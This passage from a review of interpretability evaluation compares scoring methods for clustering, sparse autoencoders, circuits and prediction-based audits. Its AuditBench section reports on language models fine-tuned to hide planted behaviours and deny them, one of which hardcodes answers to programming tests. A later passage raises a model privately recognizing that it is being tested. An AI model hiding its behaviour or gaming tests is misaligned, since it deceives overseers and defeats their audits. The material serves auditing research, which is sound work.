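3. Six different tables have these row and column totals, so telling Bob which one applies takes 2.58 bits.

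The net saving is 0.75 bits. (The usual formula approximates the exact count for large n, so it gives 2.78 bits for the saving in step 2.) Newman and colleagues call the net saving the reduced mutual information. It equals the saving in step 2 minus log₂ Ω, where Ω is the number of tables with the given totals. With 100 neurons in two modules of 50 and 80% placed correctly, sending the table takes less than 6 bits and the saving is about 30, so ignoring the table does little harm. If a tool puts every neuron in its own group, the table lists each neuron's module, so it contains the same information as the key. Sending it takes exactly as many bits as it saves, and the net information is zero.

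Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2024), in *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables*, argue that this first version often overcorrects. It uses the same number of bits to encode every possible table, as if all were equally likely. But researchers mostly compare partitions that are fairly similar, and those produce tables with a few large cells and many small ones. A good code would use few bits for such tables. With a perfect answer to the ten-neuron problem, for example, the first version still subtracts 2.58 bits for a table that Bob could almost have guessed. Jerdee and colleagues instead use a code based on the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution, which has a parameter for how uneven the entries tend to be.

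Any particular code gives only an upper bound on the minimum number of bits needed, as Jerdee and colleagues acknowledge, because a shorter code might exist. The reduced score therefore depends on the code, just as AMI depends on the null model, and a paper that reports the score should specify the code.

### Dividing by the key's information alone

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman's second objection is to the normalizer. All four normalizers above can depend on H(tool), so the entropy of a tool's own answer can raise or lower its score. In the 96-neuron example, the tool that misplaced one neuron in eight reveals 1.26 bits about each neuron's module, and the tool that merged the modules reveals 1 bit. But the second tool scores higher with the arithmetic mean, because its coarser answer has less entropy, which makes the denominator smaller.

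They propose dividing by the key's information about itself, which is the same for every tool, so the tools always rank in order of the information they provide. Applied to plain mutual information, this change would give homogeneity, and a tool that put every neuron in its own group would get a perfect score. The usual normalizers partly offset that error by penalizing high-entropy answers, so removing the penalty without also subtracting the information needed to describe the table makes the error worse. Their recommended measure makes both changes by dividing the reduced information between tool and key by the reduced information of the key with itself. In the ten-neuron example, using the simple code from 2019, this is 0.75/5.39, or 0.14.

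The measure is asymmetric, so it suits comparing a tool with planted ground truth but is awkward for comparing two tools when neither is the reference.

The three researchers tested the practical consequences on community detection, which means finding densely connected groups of nodes in a network. They generated random networks of 200 to 51,200 nodes with planted communities and varied the number of connections between communities, since more of these connections make the communities harder to find. They ran six algorithms, then scored the best three with six measures: plain, adjusted and reduced mutual information, each with symmetric and asymmetric normalization.

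All six measures gave the InfoMap algorithm the highest scores on large networks with clear communities. The other two algorithms were versions of modularity maximization, which looks for groups with more internal connections than chance would produce. One was the standard version, and the other had a setting that favors small groups. Where InfoMap did worse, the choice of measure changed which algorithm ranked first. Ordinary NMI mostly ranked the small-group version first, while the asymmetric reduced measure ranked the standard version first.

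The disagreement alone doesn't show which score is right, but two other results count against NMI. In much of the disputed range, the small-group version returned far more communities than the researchers had planted. When the communities were too faint for any algorithm to find in theory, most of the measures gave every algorithm a negative score, but ordinary NMI still credited the small-group version with finding structure.

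AMI and the reduced measure gave similar results overall, although AMI gave algorithms somewhat higher scores on the faintest communities. So for most purposes, switching from NMI to AMI brings most of the benefit, and AMI is easier to find in standard software.

All this evidence comes from networks, and the tests included no interpretability tools. The problem should also arise whenever tools return very different numbers of groups, because it follows from the arithmetic of the contingency table. For instance, Rai and colleagues' automatic rule for clustering examples divided them too finely, and plain NMI would have understated that error.

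Researchers disagree about whether a fine division is an error. Rosenberg and Hirschberg criticized an earlier measure by Byron Dom, which also penalizes description length, arguing that extra groups do not in themselves make an answer worse. They clustered spoken words by ten acoustic features and compared the result with five hand-labeled types of pitch accent. Dom's measure peaked at ten clusters and then fell. The V-measure was still rising at about 30, because homogeneity improved while completeness held roughly steady, and they considered the finer answer better. But the V-measure has no correction for chance, and homogeneity tends to rise with the number of clusters even when the clusters are random, so their experiment would need an adjusted score to show that the extra clusters had captured anything real.

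## The case for scoring each planted feature or component separately

ARI and AMI reduce a contingency table to one number, and a tool can miss an entire planted mechanism without changing that number much. In the loss-kernel example, a tool that returned only addition and division would still have an ARI of 0.99 if the key also listed the zero dividends as a third mechanism. Checking each mechanism separately would show that the tool has no group for the zero dividends.

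To score each planted mechanism separately, a researcher must first match it with part of the tool's output. Pair counting and information scores don't require this step, but separate scores show which mechanisms the tool found. The same approach works for SAE latents.

### Matching groups

One-to-one matching lets each found group count for only one planted group, and the researcher looks for the pairing in which paired groups share the most items. A simpler method credits each planted group with whichever found group contains most of it, but a tool that put every item in one group would then get a perfect score, because several planted groups can be matched to the same found group.

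Taking the largest cell first doesn't always find that pairing. Gagolewski gives an example with three groups of 100 items:

| Planted group | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 21 | 40 | 39 |
| C | 39 | 39 | 22 |

Picking the largest remaining cell each time gives 50 + 40 + 22 = 112 correct items. Pairing B with group 3 and C with group 2 gives 50 + 39 + 39 = 128. With 20 groups there are about 2.4 quintillion possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows only with the cube of the number of groups.

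Gagolewski's own score, normalized clustering accuracy (NCA), takes the share of each planted group that lies in its matched group and combines the shares:

NCA = (sum of shares − 1) / (k − 1),

where k is the number of planted groups. A tool that spreads every planted group evenly over k found groups gets shares of 1/k, which add up to 1, so it scores 0. The ten-neuron tool from the earlier sections has two shares of 0.8 and scores 0.6. The tool that missed the zero dividends has shares of 1, 1 and 0, so its NCA is 0.5.

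Every planted group has equal weight in NCA, whatever its size. Surplus found groups cost the tool only the items they take away. If the key lists just addition and division, a tool that also finds the zero dividends scores 0.99. (Gagolewski suggests this treatment of unequal group numbers as an extension, and leaves its properties for later work.)

NCA also responds more predictably to improvements. Gagolewski generated 10,000 random tables in which each planted group had an obvious match, then moved one misplaced item in each to its correct group. NCA and three simpler matching scores never fell, but all the other indices, including ARI and NMI, sometimes did.

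The choice of score can change which algorithm looks good. Gagolewski ranked ten clustering algorithms by their median scores on 64 benchmark datasets. The same two algorithms took the top two places under every score, but single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups, came third by NMI and last by NCA. Fränti (2026) describes a similar problem with NMI in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* One algorithm scored 0.96 on a dataset although it had put 18 of the 100 clusters in the wrong place.

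Fränti recommends counting such errors with the centroid index. An interpretability version would count the planted mechanisms that have no counterpart in the tool's answer. That count is easy to understand, but it can be zero even when the matched groups fit badly at their edges. For finer comparisons, Fränti recommends plain matched accuracy if every item should count equally, and the pair-set index, which Fränti helped develop, if large groups should not dominate.

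Matching scores still need to be corrected for chance. NCA averages 0.29 over all 252 ways of splitting the ten neurons into two groups of five. The tool's 0.6 is better than that, but a reader who took 0 as the chance level would overestimate how far the tool beats chance.

### Matching latents to planted features

The same procedure works for an SAE once a similarity replaces the count in each cell. *SynthSAEBench* computes its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) in three steps:

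1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every latent's direction and every planted direction, ignoring the sign. This gives a matrix with one row per feature and one column per latent.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Average the similarity over the matched pairs.

For L latents and N planted features, with all directions scaled to length 1,

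MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |w_j · d_i|,

where the sum runs over the matched pairs of latent direction w_j and planted direction d_i.

In a constructed example, an SAE has three latents and the key has three planted features at right angles to one another.

| Planted feature | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

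The best pairing is A with latent 2, B with latent 1 and C with latent 3, so MCC is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.90)/3 = 0.73. Latent 1 is paired with B, even though it is closer to A, because no other latent is a reasonable match for B.

Other papers match differently. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares SAEs from two language models and has no planted truth, repeatedly pairs the two most similar unmatched latents. In the example, this rule would match B to latent 2 and give an average of 0.58. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also reports an "MCC", but matches each concept to its best latent, even if that latent is already matched to another concept. In the example, both A and B would match latent 1, and the average would be 0.75. The paper also correlates activations instead of comparing directions, so its MCC is a different score from *SynthSAEBench*'s.

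Comparing activations can make a poor latent look good when the planted features tend to occur together, a problem that comparing directions avoids. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial codes with known faults and found that MCC could reach 0.97 for codes that still mixed the features. Suppose each of two latents responds to its own feature at full strength and to the other feature at half strength. If the features are independent, each latent has a correlation of 0.89 with its own feature. If the features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, each latent's correlation with its own feature rises to 0.98, although the latents are as mixed as before.

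MCC is an average, so three other scores help to interpret it:

- **Feature uniqueness** is the number of different planted features that are some latent's closest match, divided by the number of latents. In the example, latents 1 and 2 are both closest to A, so uniqueness is 2/3.
- **Per-feature F1** treats each latent as a detector for its closest planted feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over latents.
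- **The feature recovery rate** is the share of planted features that have a latent at or above some cosine similarity. At a threshold of 0.9 the example SAE recovers one feature in three, at 0.7 two, and at 0.6 all three, so a paper that reports a recovery rate must state its threshold.

The recovery rate matters because the Hungarian algorithm finds the best available partner, which may still be a poor match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about comparing two SAEs. One can match their latents by the directions that read from the activations or by the directions that write back to them. The two matchings can agree on most latents even when only a small fraction closely resemble their partners.

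### Features with no latent

MCC divides by the smaller of the two dictionary sizes, so unmatched entries in the larger dictionary don't affect it. In the extreme case, an SAE with a single latent that exactly matches one of 16,384 planted features has an MCC of 1. Its uniqueness is also 1, and so is its F1 if the latent fires at the right times. Only the recovery rate, 1 in 16,384, reflects the features the SAE missed.

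*SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents. Even with a perfect MCC, an SAE of that size would leave 12,288 planted features, three quarters of the total, without a latent of their own. *SynthSAEBench* argues for the narrow size because language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents, so a useful architecture has to learn clean features even when it can't learn all of them. That justifies dividing by the number of latents for comparing how clean they are. For estimating whether the SAE would have found a particular planted feature, the right denominator is the number of planted features, and no SAE of this size could then score much above 25%.

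When the SAE has more latents than the key has features, the Hungarian algorithm has more candidates for each feature, and the surplus latents drop out of the average. Joshi and colleagues found that this raises MCC for codes that mix features, and that even random codes score higher as the number of latents grows. Another popular score, which measures how far each latent relates to only one feature, remained perfect in their tests when a code had lost nine of ten planted features.

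### How SAE architectures compare

*SynthSAEBench* includes several of the difficulties that SAEs face in language models. It arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Base firing rates range from 0.05% to 40%, and about 34 features are active per sample on average.

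The benchmark's creators trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each, with between 15 and 45 active latents per sample and five runs at each setting. A standard SAE limits activity by penalizing the sum of its latent activations. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, and JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs its input using only its first 128 latents, and again using the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096, which encourages it to learn general features first.

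Matching Pursuit, the family that exploits interference between features, gave the best reconstructions but scored poorly on MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 despite reconstructing poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal.

The Matryoshka result may depend partly on the benchmark. The benchmark's creators improved this architecture with a new training term, and the planted trees suit a method that learns general features first. But they found the same ranking with deeper trees, different firing rates and stronger correlations, so Matryoshka's lead is not specific to one setting.

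MCC and F1 sometimes disagree. When the benchmark's creators made the strength of each feature vary more from one firing to the next, MCC rose and F1 fell for every architecture, and at the highest variation the standard SAE had the best MCC. Their explanation is that variation makes a feature's direction easier to learn but also produces weak firings, which are hard to tell from interference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that firing too often lowers a latent's F1 but not necessarily its MCC. MCC is therefore more relevant for steering a model along a feature's direction, and F1 for detecting the feature.

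Even the best SAE fell well short of logistic regression probes at detecting features. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, while the probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974. Part of that gap comes from how *SynthSAEBench* compared them. It tuned each probe's firing threshold for F1, but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The probes also covered only the 4,096 most common features. Still, the gap shows that the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate.

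An average over thousands of latents doesn't show what went wrong with any one of them, but the similarity matrix can. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines this matrix for toy models, including one with 50 planted features. When the SAE has as many active latents per sample as there are active features, each latent matches one feature. When it has too few, latents combine features that tend to fire together, and latents for common features are affected most. A single MCC would show that the SAE with too few active latents was worse, but the matrix shows which features it combined, which suggests a cause.

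### Features shared among several latents

One-to-one matching assumes that each planted feature should have one latent. In a constructed example, two latents are at right angles, and both lie 45 degrees from a planted feature's direction. Adding them in equal amounts reproduces the feature exactly. But each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with it, so the feature counts as missed at a threshold of 0.9, and MCC can match only one latent to it.

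Joshi and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a code represents a voltage by two numbers. The voltage is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the pair determines it, but neither number predicts it alone. The voltage will appear to be missing under any score that compares features with latents one at a time. Letting several latents match the same feature doesn't help, because each still gets a separate score.

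The usual alternative is to train a linear probe to predict the planted feature from all the latents together, and report how much of the feature's variance the probe explains. Of the three common scores that Joshi and colleagues tested most closely, this was the only one that remained reliable when tested with correlated features, surplus latents and random codes. The probe would recover the shared direction in the first example but not the voltage, which isn't a linear combination of the two numbers.

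However, the probe gives full credit to a code that mixes every feature into every latent, as long as the mixing can be undone. *SynthSAEBench*'s probes did very well on the raw activations, without an SAE. A score that allows any combination of latents therefore credits an SAE for information that was already in the activations.

Whether splitting a feature across latents is a failure depends on how people will use the latents. Someone who reads them one by one, looking for a latent that means "military context", would miss a feature split across two. A low matching score correctly predicts this. An automated monitor that can combine latents loses nothing from the split. Limiting the probe to a few latents is a reasonable compromise.

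### Precision and recall for circuits

Circuits don't need matching, because the tool's answer and the key both use edges from the same set. Precision is the share of the returned edges that belong to the planted circuit, and recall is the share of the planted edges that the tool returned. Both are zero for a tool that returns every edge except the planted ones, but ARI would give that tool a perfect score.

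Most tools give each edge an importance score, and the researcher chooses the cutoff. For every possible cutoff, a ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of non-circuit edges that the tool returns. The area under this curve is the ROC-AUC from the loss-kernel experiment. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-circuit edge. Random rankings average 0.5. The same measures work for nodes.

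*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 transformers for tests of this kind. In 85 of them, the planted circuit comes from a Tracr program, and in the other it is a simplified version of a circuit proposed for GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to carry out these computations because compiled models have unrealistic weights.

Their method builds on interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of the program to a component of the transformer. The researchers run the program on one input but replace the value of one step with the value that step has on a second input. They make the same replacement in the assigned component and train the transformer until its output matches the program's.

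This training never replaces the activations of unassigned components, so those components can still help compute the output. Gupta and colleagues' strict version also replaces these activations and trains the transformer to give the original answer anyway. In the 16 models they used for their main tests, replacing the activations of any component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none.

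The planted circuit is most trustworthy as an answer key for the kind of replacement used in training, and it is less exact under other interventions. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead, zeroing one component outside the circuit in one model changed every output. They note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable because it can push a network into states it never normally reaches, but they accept that the circuits may not be "entirely true".

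Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods by area under the ROC curve, computed over edges. ACDC works backward from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the result by less than a threshold. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off, and an edgewise version does the same for edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. EAP with integrated gradients averages several gradients for a better estimate.

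ACDC clearly beat node-based subnetwork probing, although an earlier evaluation on circuits found by hand had found no clear difference between the two. Some of the gap may come from converting nodes to edges, because Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as returned whenever both its ends were in the circuit. ACDC's advantage over the edgewise version of subnetwork probing was statistically significant but tiny. If one score was chosen at random from each method, ACDC's was higher about 54% of the time. ACDC was not distinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients, and plain EAP came last.

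Plain EAP did much better in a second test. For *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with a known circuit for working out which of two people in a sentence received something. Plain EAP had a ROC area between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on what it substituted for the removed activations, and the two variants with integrated gradients had 0.71 and 0.81. Gupta and colleagues had noticed unusually small gradients in their models, possibly because they trained the models to perfect accuracy, and suggested that these small gradients could explain EAP's failure. If so, their ranking partly reflects how they planted the circuits.

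Small gaps between scores in Mueller and colleagues' test mean little, because the test used only one planted model and random rankings scored 0.44 instead of 0.5. But there was a large gap for measuring each edge's effect directly, which EAP only approximates. This method scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when several are removed together.

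ROC area can also make a tool look more useful than it is, because most of a network's edges usually lie outside the circuit. In a constructed example, a network has 1,000 edges, 20 of them in a planted circuit. At some cutoff, a tool returns 18 of the circuit edges and 49 of the other 980. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, which is consistent with a ROC area of about 0.93. But only 18 of the 67 edges it returned are correct, a precision of 27%. If the network had 10,000 edges and the same 20 in the circuit, the same two rates would mean 499 wrong edges and a precision of 3.5%, with the ROC area unchanged.

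ROC area is still a fair way to compare how well two methods rank the edges of the same model, but precision at a realistic cutoff is more useful to someone who has to inspect the returned edges by hand.

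## The case for testing predictions and interventions instead of labels

Precision and recall measure how many edges a tool got right, but a circuit with most of the right edges may still fail if it lacks a component that supplies information the others need. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore tested whether circuits from GPT-2 could do the model's task on their own. In one task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads text such as "Mary and John were out, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

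To test a circuit, they ran the model on the sentence but fed every connection outside the circuit the activations from a corrupted version, in which a third name replaces the second "John". The circuit's faithfulness is

(m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's performance, b is the whole model's performance on the original sentences and b′ is its performance on the corrupted ones. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit could contain 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit and have a faithfulness of 0. They concluded that measuring overlap "is no substitute for measuring faithfulness".

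The argument also applies beyond circuits. People look inside a model to predict what it will do or to find problems they would otherwise miss, so an explanation that helps with this is useful whether or not it matches a label. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for interpretability claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The online essay *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that people can easily detect from behavior. That suggests testing interpretability tools on problems where behavior alone doesn't reveal the answer.

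### Helping an investigator find a behavior

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) graded tools by whether they helped an investigator find a model's hidden behavior. They fine-tuned 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit it. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if a classifier judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 tool configurations.

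The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The most successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and didn't look inside the target. The best of these had the target continue raw text without chat formatting, and it reached 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's activations did worse than these prompting tools, although some beat chat alone on targets trained in certain ways. SAEs and the logit lens added little. Steering the target toward honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models' answers included false confessions, which the investigator then pursued.

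A tool can supply the right evidence and still score badly if the investigator doesn't notice the evidence or misinterprets it. On a model that hardcodes answers to programming tests, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered a plain text-completion tool, the investigator never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. The low scores are fair if the goal is to choose a tool for this investigator. They are a weaker measure of how much information a tool extracts, and a better investigator could change the ranking.

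AuditBench still relies on labels, because the classifier compares the guesses with a description of the planted behavior. An investigator that found a real fault Llama had all along would get no credit. The description can also be wrong about the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, using criteria they had set in advance, and only seven clearly showed their documented behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that the Qwen models displayed their behaviors, so the two groups may have set different thresholds. But if Kane, Jiao and colleagues are right, an investigator that reported nothing unusual in one of the other six would fail despite describing the model correctly.

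### Predicting held-out decisions

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a tool helps predict a model's decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no questions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on ten fields such as its brand, year and color. The rule is a decision tree that checks one to four of these fields. An agent sees ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output on those inputs, and writes down its best guess at the rule. Another language model then applies that guess to 90 new inputs.

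A third of the models learned to give a true reason with each decision, a third to give a false reason citing fields that the rule ignores, and a third to give no reason. Zhong and colleagues drew out a reason by making the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". The table shows the percentage of new decisions that each method predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

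| Information used | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Decisions and a vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

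When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked as well as any tool. Otherwise the best method was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

The method in the last row samples decision trees that fit the ten known decisions and lets them vote on each new input. It uses no language-model agent and has no access to the model's internals. On models with false reasons, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. This shows how much of a prediction score can come from knowing what form the hidden rule takes. A real auditor wouldn't know that the rule was a decision tree.

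Prediction also becomes a weak test when the rules are hard. Each rule returns yes for 40% to 60% of inputs, so a method could score up to 60% by always giving the more common answer. On rules that check four fields, all the methods scored about 57% to 61%.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary models with no planted behaviors. They used a language model to find surprising behaviors and look for the causes by editing the prompt. In one case, they asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function *randomNum(max, min)*. Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to *a* and *b* reduced the errors to one in 30, so the misleading names were causing most of them.

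Each experiment of this kind gives a claim to test, such as "renaming the parameters would change whether Gemma misstates the range". Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations: an SAE, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words).

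None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, and this held for both target models and for predictors from two other model families. Yet all three tools had helped investigators in earlier tests on planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes a concept stand out because it shows up in the activations even when nothing in the prompt concerns it. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt already, and the tool would have to show that it caused the behavior. Such a link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behavior.

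If this explanation is right, it is a serious problem for planted labels, because a tool could match them by detecting traces of the planting. The counterfactual test may be too hard, though. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor intervene on the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. Some effects may be unpredictable without running it, and nobody knows the best possible score.

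They also concede that predicting these outcomes has no direct use, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and observe the result. They mean the test to stand in for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had privately recognized that it was being tested.

### Reproducing behavior with a circuit

Whether a circuit reproduces a model's behavior depends partly on which behavior researchers check. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) separated the IOI prompts that GPT-2 got right from those it got wrong. They tested the published circuit and three circuits found automatically, replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits gave GPT-2's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts GPT-2 got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

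An average over all prompts hides this because GPT-2 rarely gets them wrong. It made 225 errors on a separate set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could miss every error and still agree with the model 99% of the time. The published circuit reproduced 14% of those errors. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75%, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The published circuit had left out parts of the computation even though its faithfulness score was 0.956.

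*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* examines a different problem, which is that faithfulness can favor the worse of two available circuits. The researchers compared circuits of equal size, so that neither could win by keeping more components, and gave each circuit two scores:

- **F**, its faithfulness, is the negative KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.)
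- **Q**, its held-out behavior, is the share of answers on which the circuit and the intact model agree, over another 100 prompts. One task instead uses the share of acceptable answers.

Calculating either score means replacing the signals outside the circuit. For Q, the replacements always come from other prompts, which the researchers call resampling. For F, they tried resampling, average signals and zeros. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other, F misranks the pair when

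Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The researchers first showed that this happens without any discovery tool. They took known circuits for 14 tasks, four from published analyses and ten from InterpBench, and swapped some of each circuit's components for others outside it. With resampling, F misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. Switching from resampling to zeros could raise the rate much further, from 4.4% to 53.4% in a task where the model must complete a year so that it falls after an earlier one. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher scored 25.5 percentage points lower on Q on average.

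They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method returned. These are the results for the four tasks from published analyses, using resampling for both scores:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
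| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

The losses are small. Each of the 100 prompts ran with three sets of replacement signals, so where a prompt has one answer, these averages amount to about three to six answers in 300. The researchers counted misrankings however small the gap, and another 100 prompts might have reversed the order of some of these pairs. Picking at random would misrank about half of the untied pairs, so F was still informative. With average signals, however, it misranked 46.2% of the pairs from EAP with integrated gradients, which is close to random.

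The researchers attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works on artificial inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the gap in Q was at least half a point and F ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the intact model's signals outside the two circuits, without changing the circuits themselves, and checked whether F then ranked the better one higher. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets.

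That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and the largest restorations undid most of the original intervention, restoring about 80% of the groups of connections outside the circuit. The smallest restorations are better evidence. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough, so the replaced signals do affect which circuit wins. Showing that they specifically cause wrong rankings would also require knowing how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking.

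The standard used in this study is itself behavioral. The researchers acknowledge that a circuit can have a high Q without recovering the mechanism, and their InterpBench results support this. On nine of the ten tasks, the circuits from EAP with integrated gradients had a higher average Q than the planted circuit, and on the tenth they tied. On one task, the planted circuit agreed with the model on 97.3% of answers, compared with 99.8% for the discovered circuits.

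The discovered circuits may still be right. To test the planted circuits, the researchers had to keep every outgoing connection of every planted component, which expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. A discovered circuit of the same size could contain the essential edges and a better selection of other edges. But Q alone isn't enough to tell whether it does, and anyone who chose circuits by Q would often reject the planted one.

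### Measuring the answer key by intervention

In a small enough network, researchers can measure every connection's effect and use the measurements as ground truth, without planting a mechanism or guessing which connections matter. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, did this with flyvis, a motion-detecting network whose wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system. Its connections fall into 604 classes, each linking one type of cell to another. Dhawan removed each class in turn and recorded how much the network's response changed.

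Removing a connection still requires a choice about what replaces its signal. Dhawan compared two replacements, the signal's average over the movie shown to the network and its average over other movies. In each of ten trained networks, he listed the 20 connections with the largest effects under each replacement. The two lists shared an average of 16.1 connections for one behavior and 15.5 for another. Repeated measurements gave the same top 20 every time, so the difference came from the choice of replacement rather than noise. A tool that recovered one list perfectly would have a precision of about 80% against the other.

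An average over other movies is preferable to an average over the same movie, because the latter leaks information about what the network is being shown. There is no similar reason to prefer that average, zero or the signal from a different behavior, because each corresponds to a different causal question. On average, only five to seven connections were in the top 20 under all three.

A mismatch between the tool and the key matters most for estimates of how strong each effect is. Dhawan calculated EAP scores for setting connections to zero and compared them with the effects of replacing signals by their average over other movies. The ROC area for finding the top 20 connections was 0.933, but the rank correlation across all 604 was only 0.126. Recalculating EAP for replacement by the average raised these to 0.970 and 0.872, so the low correlation was mostly due to the mismatch rather than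 to EAP itself.

### The reply from those who keep the labels

A tool can raise a prediction score without locating any mechanism. In Pando, the models' own stated reasons gave the highest score in the table, 81.8%, and getting them required no look inside. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder: a tool may appear to reveal something internal when simply asking the model would have revealed it too. They prove a limit on how much a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy:

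gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of known decisions and V is the model's stated reason. The term I is the information that the tool adds about the decision once the agent has everything else, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the tool adds no information, it can't improve the best prediction. Otherwise the limit is loose, since it allows a gain of five percentage points from only 0.005 nats. The main practical lesson is to compare an agent that has the tool with the same agent working from the same examples and stated reasons without it.

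That comparison can change how we interpret a good score. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines tools that, like the natural-language autoencoder, describe a model's activations in words. On some tasks from earlier evaluations, the descriptions seemed to add nothing beyond what the describing model could get by reading the original input.

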